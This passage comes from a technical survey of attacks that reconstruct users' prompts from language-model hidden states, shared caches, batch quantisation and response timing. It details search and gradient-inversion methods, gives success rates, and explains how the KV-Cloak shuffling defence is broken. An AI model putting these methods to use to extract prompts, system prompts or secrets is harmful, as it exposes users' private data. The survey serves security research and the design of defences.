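| Depth | Gemma-2-2B: exact match | Gemma-2-2B: threshold | Llama-3.1-8B: exact match | Llama-3.1-8B: threshold |
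|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 22 | 100% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 100% | 70 | 100% | 7.1 |
| 11 | 100% | 204 | 100% | 18.3 |
| 16 | 100% | 293 | 100% | 29 |
| 21 | 100% | 400 | 99.9% | 76 |
| 26 | 100% | 318 | 99.7% | 156 |

Only four of the 12,000 reconstructions contained an error. Depth 26 is the last layer of this Gemma model, while the Llama model has 32 layers. A smaller experiment with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

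The best threshold generally rises with depth. Thomas and colleagues suggest this is because small numerical differences grow as they pass through more layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the states of different prompts also tend to move apart with depth, so a higher threshold does not necessarily cause more confusion between tokens.

The rare errors occur because the attacker accepts the first token within the distance threshold. Suppose the threshold is 156, a wrong token is at distance 140 and the correct one is at distance 20. If the language model ranks the wrong token higher, the attacker tests it first, accepts it and never tests the correct one. This mainly happened when a prompt contained an unexpected newline or hyphen. Accidental repetitions, as in "the price price was high", sometimes caused the same problem, but grammatical ones such as "had had" did not.

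Testing the whole vocabulary and taking the closest token would avoid these errors, but for Llama it would require 128,000 guesses per token instead of about 100. Lowering the threshold would also prevent some of the errors, but whenever the numerical discrepancy exceeded the threshold, the correct token would fail the test and the attacker would have to go through the entire vocabulary.

Luo and colleagues use a relative rule that does not need a separate threshold for each layer. The attacker tests candidates in batches and accepts one if its distance is more than three standard deviations below the average for its batch. This still lets the search stop early.

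A wrong token also affects every later guess, because the attacker includes it in the text used to make them. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, measured this effect with a related attack on GPT-2 Small that also commits to one token at a time. For 2,000 ten-token prompts, they added up the mismatch between the observed states and those of the recovered tokens. The total stayed near 10⁻¹¹ when every token was correct, but jumped after a wrong token and kept rising at later positions. By the end of the prompt, the totals for correct and incorrect reconstructions differed by about ten orders of magnitude.

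An attacker can therefore locate a mistake without knowing the prompt, then go back and try another token. The jump would probably stand out less in a real attack, because the victim's hardware may differ from the attacker's, and then even correct tokens would leave some mismatch.

### Why only one token should fit

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that decoder-only language models, which use causal attention, are injective with probability one, meaning that any two different prompts lead to different hidden states at their last positions.

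The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function of the model's weights. For standard transformers, this function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a thin curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The proof gives one set of weights for which the two states differ, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the states identical.

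Training preserves this property because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but can't squeeze a region with volume into a set with none. The result also covers all pairs of prompts at once, because a finite vocabulary and a limited context length allow only a finite number of prompts.

The search requires only that two different tokens after the same text give different states at the layer the attacker reads, which is a special case of this result. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the states almost surely differ at any layer.

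The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and does not establish how far apart the states are, so two states could differ by less than a computer can represent. It covers gradient descent on the full dataset or in small batches, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which uses a different update rule. The proof also excludes quantised weights, which developers round to a small set of values to save memory, and activation functions with sharp corners. Excluding these functions affects few current models, since all 18 in the researchers' survey use analytic activations.

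The researchers therefore also looked for collisions directly. They compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were the same. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every vocabulary token to each and compared the resulting states. For Gemma-3-1B, they compared more than 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions. The second test is more relevant to the search because it compares different tokens after the same text, but it covers only ten prompts.

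### How much mismatch the search tolerates

For a given preceding text, Nikolaou and colleagues define the margin as the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens,

Δ = min ‖h(v) − h(v′)‖, over all pairs of different tokens v and v′,

where h(v) is the state that token v would produce. They measure ordinary Euclidean distance here. If the observed state differs from the correct one by less than Δ/2, recovery is still exact, provided that the attacker sets the acceptance threshold between the size of this error and Δ/2.

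For example, if the margin is 4 and the error is 1, the correct token's state is at distance 1 from the observed state. Every other token's state is at least 4 from the correct one, so it is at least 3 from the observed one. Any threshold between 1 and 2 accepts the correct token and rejects the rest.

This condition is stricter than necessary, because Δ depends on the two closest tokens in the whole vocabulary, even if neither is the correct one. At each position, the attacker only needs enough distance between the correct token and the token closest to it.

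The attacker doesn't know the margin in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small threshold and raising it only if no token passes, or calibrating it on known text at the same layer, as Thomas and colleagues did. The first approach guards against early false matches, but it adds a full pass through the vocabulary whenever the initial threshold is too small.

### Using the observed state to choose guesses

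SipIt, Nikolaou and colleagues' version of the search, needs at most T|V| tests for a prompt of T tokens, the same worst case as before. The published procedure for the attack by Thomas and colleagues stops at the first match, although Nikolaou and colleagues describe it as having to score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token. The two methods differ mainly in how they order the guesses and in SipIt's formal guarantee.

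SipIt uses gradients to order its guesses. It puts a trial vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and adjusts it so that the resulting state moves closer to the observed one. After each adjustment, it tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the trial vector. The observed state therefore affects which token is tested next, whereas a language model's ranking depends only on the text recovered so far.

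On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. About ten of the prompts were random token sequences. SipIt averaged 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when the same search tried tokens in random order. Słowikowski and Majewski later ran the released SipIt code on the last layer of the same model. It recovered all 100 of their ten-token prompts exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token.

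Nikolaou and colleagues also tested SipIt on two larger models with weights quantised to 4 bits, using 50 prompts of ten tokens. SipIt again recovered every token. The number of guesses per token is the share of the vocabulary it explored multiplied by the vocabulary size.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Share explored | Guesses per token | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 0.19% | About 61 | 112 s |
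| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,255 | 0.21% | About 269 | 549 s |

The shares for the unquantised models were similar, at 0.21% and 0.22%. If the times are per prompt, each guess took about 0.2 seconds on both quantised models, so Llama took longer almost entirely because it needed more guesses.

The researchers conclude that the number of guesses grows in proportion to vocabulary size. Two models are weak evidence for this, but if it holds, SipIt would need about 540 guesses per token for Gemma 2, roughly five times as many as the language-model ranking needs.

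Ranking candidates with a language model loses its advantage on unpredictable text. The model predicts the tokens of a random password poorly, so the number of guesses could approach |V|/2. SipIt, which uses gradients, does not have this weakness. On 100-token prompts for GPT-2, it took an average of 107 seconds for random sequences, 129 for Wikipedia text and 146 for text from the model's training data. The times varied widely within each group, so the differences may not mean much, but random text was clearly not harder. An attacker looking for passwords or access keys would probably do better with gradients.

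### What changes with depth

Depth has a much larger effect on the amount of computation the search needs than on its accuracy. When a language model ranks the candidates, the order depends only on the recovered text, so the correct token has the same rank whether the states come from the first layer or the last. Deeper states therefore take about the same number of guesses, but each guess has to pass through more layers.

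By a rough count, recovering a token from Llama-3.1-8B with 100 guesses takes about 20 times as much computation at depth 26 as at depth 1. With caching, each guess at depth 26 requires running one token through 26 layers, so 100 guesses require 2,600 layer computations. Ranking the candidates takes one pass through all 32 layers, which brings the total to 2,632 per position, compared with 132 at depth 1. Recovering a 50-token prompt at depth 26 takes only about 80 times as much computation as processing the prompt once, which is feasible for anyone who can already run the model.

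SipIt's running time depends even less on depth. Nikolaou and colleagues timed it at different layers on prompts of 20 to 200 tokens and found only a slight increase from the first layer to the last. They suggest that SipIt needs fewer guesses at deeper layers because the states there contain richer information, and that this offsets the extra time each guess takes.

This explanation is plausible, but they report only the running time by layer, not the number of guesses. Steps that take equally long at any depth could produce the same pattern. For example, SipIt ranks the whole vocabulary by distance to the trial vector after each adjustment. Counting the guesses at each layer would show which explanation is right.

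### What the attacker must have

The attacker needs the weights of the embedding table and of every layer up to the one that produced the hidden states. Later layers only help rank candidates, which another language model could do instead. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their work, presents the attack as a threat to open-weights models, which anyone can download. If a model is closed, only the company that runs it and anyone else who obtains the weights can carry out the search.

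Keeping the embedding table secret may not stop the server from testing candidate tokens. Two privacy schemes, STIP and Centaur, give the server a shuffled version of the model's weights without this table. But many models use the same matrix for embeddings and for scoring the next token, so the server still has a shuffled copy of the table. If the two matrices are different, the server can collect embeddings from users' requests and build a list of candidates from them.

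When the attacker has a hidden state for every position, the search can confirm each token against its own state, even if the states are out of order. Thomas and colleagues tested a scheme that shuffles the numbers within each state and then shuffles the states. The attacker can sort the numbers in the candidate's state and the observed state before comparing them, and check each candidate against all the unmatched states. This recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts exactly from Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama. Recovery was lowest at depth 26 for both models, but less than one percentage point below recovery at depth 1.

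Missing states are a much bigger obstacle. If the attacker lacks the state for one position, they have to guess that token together with the next one, which means up to 128,000², or 16 billion, pairs. A language model would narrow each token to about 100 candidates, leaving 10,000 pairs, so a single gap offers little protection. Five missing states in a row would leave about 100⁶, or a trillion, combinations. In *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) use this weakness in the attack as a defence by dividing the token positions among several machines. They report that the scheme resists a generalised version of their own attack.

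The attacker's copy must reproduce the victim's states closely enough for the correct token to stand out. The tests on 4-bit models provide limited evidence on this point. Nikolaou and colleagues present them as a test of robustness to noise, but they appear to have used the same quantised model to produce the states and to search for the tokens. If so, rounding creates no mismatch between the victim's states and the copy's, because it affects both equally. A stricter test would take the states from a quantised model and run the search on the original one.

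## When guesses or calibration must go through the live service

An attacker without the model's weights, or without access to the hidden states, can't test guesses privately and may have to send every one to the live service. If the attacker can read stored states but a defence has scrambled them, sending known text once may be enough to learn how to undo the scrambling.

### Sharing a batch with the victim

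Providers process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. Many also quantise the numbers inside the model to 8 bits. In dynamic quantisation, the software sets the size of the rounding step during each run, from the smallest and largest values present:

α = (max − min) / 255.

Some software computes a single α for the whole batch, so one user's text affects the rounding of another user's numbers. Suppose the attacker's values run from −2 to 2, which on their own would give a step of 0.016. If the victim's values run from −3 to 7.2, the shared step is 0.04, and the probabilities the attacker receives change slightly.

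Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) call this leak Quantamination in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*. The attacker records the probability of their own top output token while sharing a batch with the victim, then repeats the run with a guess in place of the victim's token. If the two probabilities match, the guess is almost certainly right. A language model ranks the guesses, as in the private search.

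The attack works while the model generates text one token at a time. But the model processes the tokens of the prompt together, so in practice the attack would mainly reveal the victim's reply.

The researchers tested three small models on sequences of up to 20 tokens, with 100 runs per setting and a four-hour limit per run. The averages exclude runs that exceeded the limit.

| Model | Text | Runs finished | Accuracy | Guesses per token |
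|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories-1M | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories-1M | News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia-70M | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

Trying tokens in random order would take about 25,000 guesses, half the vocabulary. The figure of 424 is for a model trained and tested on children's stories. All 100 of its runs finished, so the time limit did not affect that figure.

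On unfamiliar text, the four-hour limit excluded most of the runs. Those runs probably needed more guesses than the ones that finished, so the averages of 8,095 and 7,489 guesses are likely well below the true ones. The accuracy also applies only to finished runs. An attacker with four hours per sequence would have fully recovered at most 12% of the Wikipedia sequences, although more time might have raised that share.

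The comparison with random search also overstates the best result, because TinyStories-1M was trained on only the 10,000 most common tokens. Searching just those in random order would take about 5,000 guesses, so the ranking reduces the number of guesses by a factor of about 12 instead of 59.

Most of the guesses go to the first token, when no context narrows the search. On children's stories, the first token took about 4,900 guesses, and each later position took 20 to 65. In a 20-token sequence, the first token would account for roughly 80% or more of all guesses. The two general-purpose models needed 200 to 2,500 guesses for most later positions.

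Foerster and colleagues ran these tests on their own processors and counted candidate tokens, not requests to a commercial service. An attacker who has the weights can make the guesses locally after observing the victim's batch once. An attacker without the weights must send every guess through the service and be able to fill whole batches with their own requests.

A live service is also noisier. The test accepts a guess only if the two log probabilities differ by less than one millionth. The researchers sent the same prompt 20 times through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers. The log probabilities varied even at temperature zero, which should make the output repeatable. Computing a separate scale for each token removes the leak entirely, and many serving systems already do this.

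### What depth does without a visible layer

An attacker who sees only output probabilities can't choose which layer to read, but the number of layers still matters. With Quantamination, more layers should make a false match less likely, because the model rounds its numbers again at each layer and a wrong guess would have to reproduce the victim's effect at every layer. In a test with image-recognition networks and randomly chosen attacker images, Foerster and colleagues identified the victim's image in 8 of 10 trials with a small network and in all 10 with networks of 18 and 50 layers. Ten trials per network are too few to measure the size of the effect.

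Greater layer depth made an earlier attack on batched prompts much harder. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and each expert can process only a limited number of tokens per batch. Under one routing method, the attacker's tokens compete with the victim's for places, and a tie between two identical tokens detectably changes the attacker's output. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used this to recover 4,833 of 4,838 tokens with about 100 live queries per token. The query count is low partly because they limited the guesses to 26 letters and a space.

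The attack also has to query a local copy of the model, and the number of these queries is proportional to 2ᴰᴺ, where D is the number of layers and N is the number of experts per layer. The researchers used only the first two layers of Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, so this factor was 2¹⁶, or 65,536. For all 32 layers it would be 2²⁵⁶. The attacker's own hardware, rather than the number of live queries, would therefore limit the attack on a deeper model.

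### Guesses tested by response time

In a shared-cache attack, response times can confirm a guess because a reply starts sooner when the service reuses stored keys and values. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses this timing difference to recover text one token at a time. Larger models give a clearer signal because a cache hit skips work in every layer. The paper estimates that computing one uncached token takes 0.045 milliseconds in a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.45 milliseconds in one with 70 billion.

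The attack targeted SGLang, an open-source serving system, over a local network. It tried to recover 200 system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer places before the user's text. The guesses came from a language model fine-tuned on other prompts from the same synthetic dataset, which favours the attacker.

A single timing measurement detected 88% of cache hits but mistook 10% of misses for hits. With ten measurements per guess, these rates improved to 99% and 0.3%. The complete attack succeeded 89.0% of the time and needed an average of 5.57 guesses, or 111.46 requests, per recovered token. Each guess takes 20 requests rather than ten because the attacker also times a comparison prompt that is known to miss, so most requests go towards reducing noise instead of trying more tokens.

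The attack stops at the first position it can't recover within 80 guesses, because the cache matches text only from the beginning. The 89% success rate therefore doesn't mean that it recovered 89% of each prompt. If every position had an independent 89% chance of success, the attack would recover about eight tokens on average before its first failure. In the experiment, it recovered an average of 11.58 tokens from the 100 prompts with the best results. The longest recovered text had 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests.

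### Why the predictor sets the limit

With ten measurements, the timing test rarely makes a mistake, so most failures occur because the correct token is not among the first 80 guesses. These guesses cover only 0.06% of Llama 3.1's vocabulary but require 1,600 requests, and trying the entire vocabulary at a single position would take about 2.6 million. A private search can try the whole vocabulary when its ranking is poor, but an attacker working through the live service depends on the next-token model to rank the correct token high enough.

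*OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a medical prompt that starts with "Patient presents skin". The researchers' predictor ranked "skin" 478th, so an attacker limited to 80 guesses would never have tried it. Such words are often the sensitive part of a prompt. The researchers trained the predictor specifically on tokens it had ranked too low, which reduced requests per token by a factor of up to 12.48. Fine-tuning it for longer on medical or financial text could make it worse, because it overfitted.

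Averaging requests only over successful recoveries leaves out the requests spent on failures. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, the attack needed about 119 requests per recovered token, but 215 with failed attempts included. They then simulated a cache that shares text only in units of at least four tokens, so the attacker has to guess all the tokens in a unit together. The share of tokens recovered fell from 91.5% to 49.0%. The number of requests per recovered token also fell, to 63, because the attack now succeeded only on predictable text. With failures included, it rose from 215 to 471.

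Larger cache blocks can make guessing free text infeasible. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that version 0.26.0 of vLLM, another serving system, no longer supports one-token blocks. Its default block has 16 tokens, so an attacker who knows nothing about the text would have to search |V|¹⁶ combinations, or about 10⁸³.

However, many business prompts follow a template, and an attacker who knows it only has to guess the missing field. An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values, and checking whether a given number is in the cache takes one request. The defence in *Mirage* (2026) avoids this weakness by delaying replies so that cache hits look like misses, which reduced the attacker's success to nearly that of random guessing.

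### One calibration for many prompts

Repeat-to-Reveal, an attack that Yi and colleagues published in November 2026, does not use its queries as guesses. The attacker is an infrastructure operator who knows the public model's weights, can submit text as a user and can read the stored caches, which are scrambled by a defence called KV-Cloak.

Luo and colleagues proposed KV-Cloak in *Shadow in the Cache*. KV-Cloak divides the cache into blocks of b tokens, mixes the numbers in each block using secret matrices, and randomly reorders the rows each time. A block of 16 rows has 16! possible orders, about 2 × 10¹³, which the designers rely on to make brute-force search infeasible.

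This argument fails when a prompt repeats one token. All 16 value vectors in a block are then identical at the first layer, so reordering them has no effect. The block varies only in the position of a marker, an extra vector that KV-Cloak adds to one row so that it can later undo its scrambling. The marker can be in any of the 16 rows, so the attacker sees b = 16 versions of the block instead of b!. Subtracting one version from another cancels the repeated token and leaves only the marker's contribution, which exposes the secrets.

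The attacker has to see every version at least once. If each is equally likely, the expected number of blocks is

b × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/b),

which is about 54 for b = 16, or 866 tokens. Yi and colleagues tested several lengths of repeated text, each with 100 sets of secrets. Calibration never worked with 512 tokens or fewer. It worked in 60 trials with 1,024 tokens and in all 100 with 2,048.

Larger blocks offer less protection than one might expect from the number of possible orders. Going from 16 to 32 rows raises that number from about 10¹³ to 10³⁵, but the expected number of tokens to collect rises only to about 4,200.

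This probe budget is far below the 32,064 tokens that the smallest classifier attack on Phi-3.5 requires. The classifier has to learn what each token's state looks like, whereas here the attacker can compute those states from the public weights and needs the live system only to learn the secrets.

After calibration, Yi and colleagues recovered every token in every complete block from 3,000 real user prompts. They tested 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability that month. The number of arrangements also fell from b! to b in two other shuffling defences, but the researchers demonstrated the full attack only on KV-Cloak.

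The attack does not recover the order of tokens within a block. A language model used to arrange them put 28.6% in the right position and got only one of 602 prompts completely correct. The average semantic similarity was 0.947, but a random order scored 0.817, so the words alone account for much of the similarity.

An attacker can identify some secrets from their tokens without knowing the tokens' order. Yi and colleagues gave the attacker the surrounding text and 100 candidate passwords, card numbers or similar values. Using the recovered tokens, the attacker picked the right value 97.5% of the time, counting ties as random guesses.

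### Why a dictionary works only at the first layer

The attacker identifies the unscrambled vectors with a dictionary that contains one value vector for each token in the vocabulary. At the first layer, the vector for token t is

v(t) = W · N(E[t]) + β,

where E[t] is the token's embedding, N is a normalisation step, and W and β are public weights. Neither the earlier text nor the token's position affects the result. For Qwen2.5-7B, a dictionary of 151,643 vectors therefore covers every possible prompt.

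At the second layer, the vectors include information from earlier tokens. "Bank" has a single value vector at the first layer, but at the second layer its vector after "river" differs from its vector after "savings". A complete dictionary for position i would need an entry for every possible sequence of i tokens, or |V|ⁱ entries in total. For Qwen2.5-7B, that is 23 billion entries at the second position and more than 10⁵¹ at the tenth.

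The left-to-right search avoids this growth because the attacker already knows the preceding text. On unprotected caches from LLaMA-7B, Luo and colleagues found that reversing the matrix multiplication and looking up the resulting embeddings gave a ROUGE-L score of 100% at the first layer, but only 4% at the middle layer and 6% at the last. The candidate search, with thresholds tuned on known text, scored 100% at all three.

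The restriction to the first layer offers little protection if the attacker can read the whole cache, which contains every layer's keys and values. It matters more in split inference, where a machine that runs only later layers never stores the first layer's values.

### Paying once or for every guess

The timing attack must start over for each prompt. At 111 requests per token, a 100-token prompt would take about 11,000 requests, assuming the predictor kept working for that many tokens. Each request repeats the text recovered so far, so the attacker would send about 560,000 tokens. Repeat-to-Reveal needs about 2,000 tokens before the first prompt and none for later ones, as long as the secrets stay the same. But it requires access to stored caches, which ordinary customers don't have.

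Refreshing the secrets stops the attacker from recovering tokens only until the next calibration. When Yi and colleagues replaced all the secrets but kept the old calibration, recovery fell from 100% to 0.41%. Replacing the marker and the row-mixing matrix, but not the column-mixing matrix, reduced it to 1.75%. Recalibrating after a full replacement brought recovery back to 100%. If the operator changed the secrets every hour, an attacker who recalibrated with 2,048 tokens each time would need about 49,000 tokens a day.

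Whether requests share secrets matters more than how often the secrets change. Calibration works only if the attacker's text and the victim's prompt pass through the same secrets, so giving each request its own secrets would prevent this. Yi and colleagues recommend this separation, along with standard authenticated encryption instead of shuffling. On Llama-3.1-8B, their encrypted version took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache, depending on prompt length, compared with about 33 for KV-Cloak.

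## Fitting an input to the observed states by gradient descent

An attacker who has the model's weights can also recover a prompt by gradient descent, instead of testing tokens one at a time. The attacker starts from arbitrary embedding vectors, adjusts them until the model's layers turn them into the observed states, and then looks up the nearest real tokens. This can work on every position at once and needs no labelled examples. But it is much more sensitive to depth than the candidate search, because the gradient for each adjustment has to pass back through every layer.

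### The objective

Let F be the computation that the first ℓ layers perform, and let hᵢ be the observed state at position i. The attacker creates a trial input X with one vector xᵢ per position and minimises

L(X) = Σ ‖F(X)ᵢ − hᵢ‖², over all positions i.

Each step uses the gradient of L, which gives the effect of a small change to each number in X, to reduce the mismatch. After the last step, the attacker replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest,

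t̂ᵢ = argmin ‖xᵢ − E[v]‖, over all tokens v,

where E[v] is the embedding of token v. Some attacks use cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance in one or both formulas.

A small error in the fit can change which token the lookup returns. Suppose embeddings had two dimensions, with "cat" at (1.0, 0.2) and "dog" at (0.9, 0.4). If the true token is "cat" and the fit stops at (0.96, 0.27), the lookup returns "cat", but if the fit stops slightly earlier, at (0.94, 0.32), it returns "dog".

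The fit can also end on a wrong input, because X may contain vectors that belong to no token. Qu and colleagues found that in large models many such inputs produce states close to the observed ones, and most of them correspond to meaningless text. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues does not exclude these false solutions, because it applies only to prompts made of real tokens. Fan and colleagues cite the theorem as support for their attack, but it supports the attack only if the fit ends on real tokens.

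### Why gradients become unstable

The gradient of L is a product with one factor for each layer,

∇L = 2 (F(X) − H) · J_ℓ · … · J₂ · J₁,

where H contains the observed states and J_k is the Jacobian of layer k, a matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. If every layer stretched a change by a factor of 1.5, the product would be about 2 after two layers and about 430,000 after 32. Real layers stretch some directions and shrink others, so a step that is too small in one direction can be far too large in another.

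Dong and colleagues measured gradients with a norm of about 10¹² when they fitted embeddings directly to the states at depth 8 of Llama-2-7B. A large gradient need not ruin the fit, because these attacks use optimisers from the Adam family, which rescale each step by the recent size of the gradient. Sudden changes in its size do more harm. On GPT-2 Small, Słowikowski and Majewski found that the mismatch often jumped early on and disrupted the fit. Capping the gradient's norm at 1 and gradually reducing the learning rate removed the jump.

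In 2020, Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan proposed giving each position one score per vocabulary token and using the softmax-weighted average of the token embeddings as the trial vector. This keeps the input close to real tokens, but Qu and colleagues reported that on Llama-7B it recovered 0.4% of tokens at depth 4 and none at depths 8 and 16.

They traced the failure to gradients that almost vanish. If the embedding values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then with high probability the absolute values of the gradients for all the scores at one position sum to at most 4σ times the norm of the gradient for the trial vector. For Llama-7B, σ is about 0.025 and that norm is usually below 5, so the sum is usually below 0.5, an average of less than 0.00002 for each of the 32,000 scores.

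### Separate methods for shallow and deep layers

Dong and colleagues therefore dropped the softmax and designed two attacks. Embedding Recovery (ER) adjusts the trial vectors directly, starting from zero. The fitted vectors sometimes grow longer than real embeddings, which leads to wrong tokens. To prevent this, the attacker can add a penalty that keeps the vectors' distribution close to that of real embeddings.

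Token Basis Selection (TBS), the attack for deeper layers, builds each trial vector from a fixed set of directions:

x = (5/π) · arctan(zB).

The rows of B are perpendicular directions obtained from the embedding table, and the attacker adjusts the weights z. For Llama-3-8B, z has 4,096 weights per position, about one-thirtieth as many as the softmax method needs. The arctan keeps every coordinate of x between −2.5 and 2.5.

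With TBS, gradients in deep layers stayed about as large as in shallow ones. The researchers attribute this to the arctan, which multiplies the gradient by (5/π) / (1 + (zB)²) in each coordinate. But when the coordinates are small, as they are for ordinary embeddings, this factor is about 1.6 and would enlarge the gradient slightly. The limit on the size of x may matter more, since it keeps the fit away from extreme inputs. The smaller number of weights can't explain TBS's advantage over ER, because ER also adjusts 4,096 numbers per position.

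Dong and colleagues tested both attacks on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, with 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens. The last column shows the average F1 of the prompts that were recovered with errors, calculated by assuming that each exact match has an F1 of 100.

| Attack | Depth | Token F1 | Exact match | F1 of prompts with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% | 75 |
| ER | 8 | 87.9 | 6.1% | 87 |
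| TBS | 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% | 66 |
| TBS | 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% | 55 |
| TBS | 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% | 66 |
| TBS | 32 | 56.0 | 4.0% | 54 |

At depth 8, the better attack depends on the attacker's goal. ER recovers slightly more tokens, but almost every prompt it reconstructs contains an error, such as "två017" in place of part of the date 2/2/2017. TBS recovers nearly half the prompts perfectly and does considerably worse on the rest. At depth 16, ER is no longer useful, with an F1 of only 7.6 on a random subset of 200 prompts.

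### The rise between depths 16 and 24

TBS generally recovers less as depth increases, but its F1 rises by 6.2 points between depths 16 and 24. The two scores have standard errors of 1.7 and 1.5, so their difference has a standard error of about 2.3. The rise is 2.7 times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Semantic similarity, BLEU and ROUGE also improve.

The number of exact matches moves the other way, falling from 152 prompts to 131. This 4.4-point drop is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Both calculations treat the two sets of results as independent, although they come from the same prompts. Comparing the results prompt by prompt would be more precise.

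The last column of the table shows how F1 can rise without an increase in the number of perfect reconstructions. Prompts with errors had an average F1 of about 55 at depth 16 and 66 at depth 24, so the failures became less severe. Dong and colleagues noticed that many reconstructions at depth 16 contained Russian or Korean tokens in place of English words.

They suspect that the cause lies in the optimisation. Progress stopped after about 20,000 steps at depth 16 but continued until about 30,000 at depth 24, so neither run used up its budget of 50,000 steps. The learning rate was the same at both depths, and a rate ten times lower did not help at depth 16. These results don't explain why the fit stalls, and the researchers leave that question to future work. Other explanations concern how the model represents tokens at different depths.

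The states at depth 16 probably still identify the prompt. The candidate search made no errors at that depth in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of layers. If the same is true of Llama-2, the dip occurs because the states are hard to fit, not because they lack information about the prompt.

### Prompts with thousands of tokens

Long prompts were less of an obstacle than the Llama-2 results might suggest. Dong and colleagues applied TBS to the states at depth 16 of Llama-3-8B, using the 25 longest prompts from each of four medical and coding datasets. The attack recovered the longest, a medical question of 4,112 tokens, with an F1 of 86.9, which still means more than 500 wrong tokens. It recovered none of the long prompts in this experiment without error.

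With the best settings, F1 averaged 97.9 on a mental health dataset, 96.7 on general medical questions, and 92.1 and 94.5 on the two coding datasets. In one mental health prompt of 384 tokens, "friend" was recovered as "boyfriend". The correct token was the third closest to the fitted vector, so checking the three closest candidates against the observed state could have corrected the error.

These results depend heavily on the settings. In one comparison, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lowered F1 from 90.6 to 78.5 on the mental health prompts and from 76.2 to 49.6 on one coding dataset. With a different set of directions in B, the higher rate did better on both datasets. The researchers used a rate of 0.01 for the deeper layers of Llama-2, 100 times the best rate for long prompts on Llama-3. The Llama-2 scores may therefore understate what a carefully tuned attack could recover,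 although one lower rate did not help at depth 16.

The choice of model can matter as much as depth. At depth 14 of 28, TBS recovered 13% of long coding prompts exactly from Qwen2.5-7B (F1 98.9) and 64% from its coding version (F1 99.8). Dong and colleagues suspect that Qwen models are easier to attack because they add a constant term to their queries, keys and values, which Llama-3 does not. They did not test this because it would require training a new model.

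Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, found that recovery fell sharply as sequences grew longer when they adjusted every position together. Their attack instead fits the first 50 tokens, freezes them and moves on to the next 50. This is possible because, under causal attention, later tokens don't affect the hidden states of earlier ones. After the last block, the attacker unfreezes all the tokens and fits them together.

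The attack also starts from an informed guess. A small model trained on 50 examples estimates the prompt from the hidden states, and the public model's final layers estimate the reply. Gu and colleagues score the prompt and reply with BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences, and average the two scores. For financial questions on Llama-3-8B, the initial guess alone scored 0.70. Fitting all positions together raised this only to 0.72, while fitting them in blocks raised it to 0.88. Smaller blocks recovered more of the prompt but took longer. The benefit of using blocks largely disappeared on short texts and smaller models, and fitting all positions together did slightly better for medical questions on a 3-billion-parameter model.

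### Attacks from different positions in a chain

Qu and colleagues attacked a much deeper model, Llama-65B, which has 80 layers. Their attack adds a second term to the objective to avoid false solutions:

L(X) = Σ ‖F(X)ᵢ − hᵢ‖² + λ Σ minᵥ ‖xᵢ − E[v]‖².

The new term measures each trial vector's distance from the nearest real embedding, and λ sets the term's weight. The attacker also keeps each coordinate within the range found in the embedding table.

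After 2,000 steps, the attacker collects two sets of tokens at each position: the ten closest to the fitted vector and ten to which Llama-7B assigns a high probability of coming next. The attacker then runs the candidate search on this short list and keeps the token whose state is closest to the observed one. Qu and colleagues recognised that searching the whole vocabulary this way could recover every token, but they thought it would take too much computation.

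They measured the contribution of each part at depth 60, on airline reviews.

| | Nearest token | Candidates checked against states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 38.5% | 65.1% |
| Fit with the added term | 54.9% | 88.4% |

Checking candidates improves recovery more than the new term does, but the two work best together, because the check can find the correct token only if it is on the list. Increasing either half of the list from 10 to 20 tokens made almost no difference.

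The next table shows results for every position the attacker could hold when three, four or five participants split the model equally. The last column is the share of names and other key terms recovered without error.

| Participants | Attacker's position | Depth | Reconstruction accuracy | Names recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2nd | 27 | 91.7% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 3rd | 54 | 89.0% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 2nd | 20 | 92.0% | 75.3% |
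| 4 | 3rd | 40 | 90.5% | 68.8% |
| 4 | 4th | 60 | 88.4% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 2nd | 16 | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 3rd | 32 | 91.0% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 4th | 48 | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 5th | 64 | 87.5% | 65.5% |

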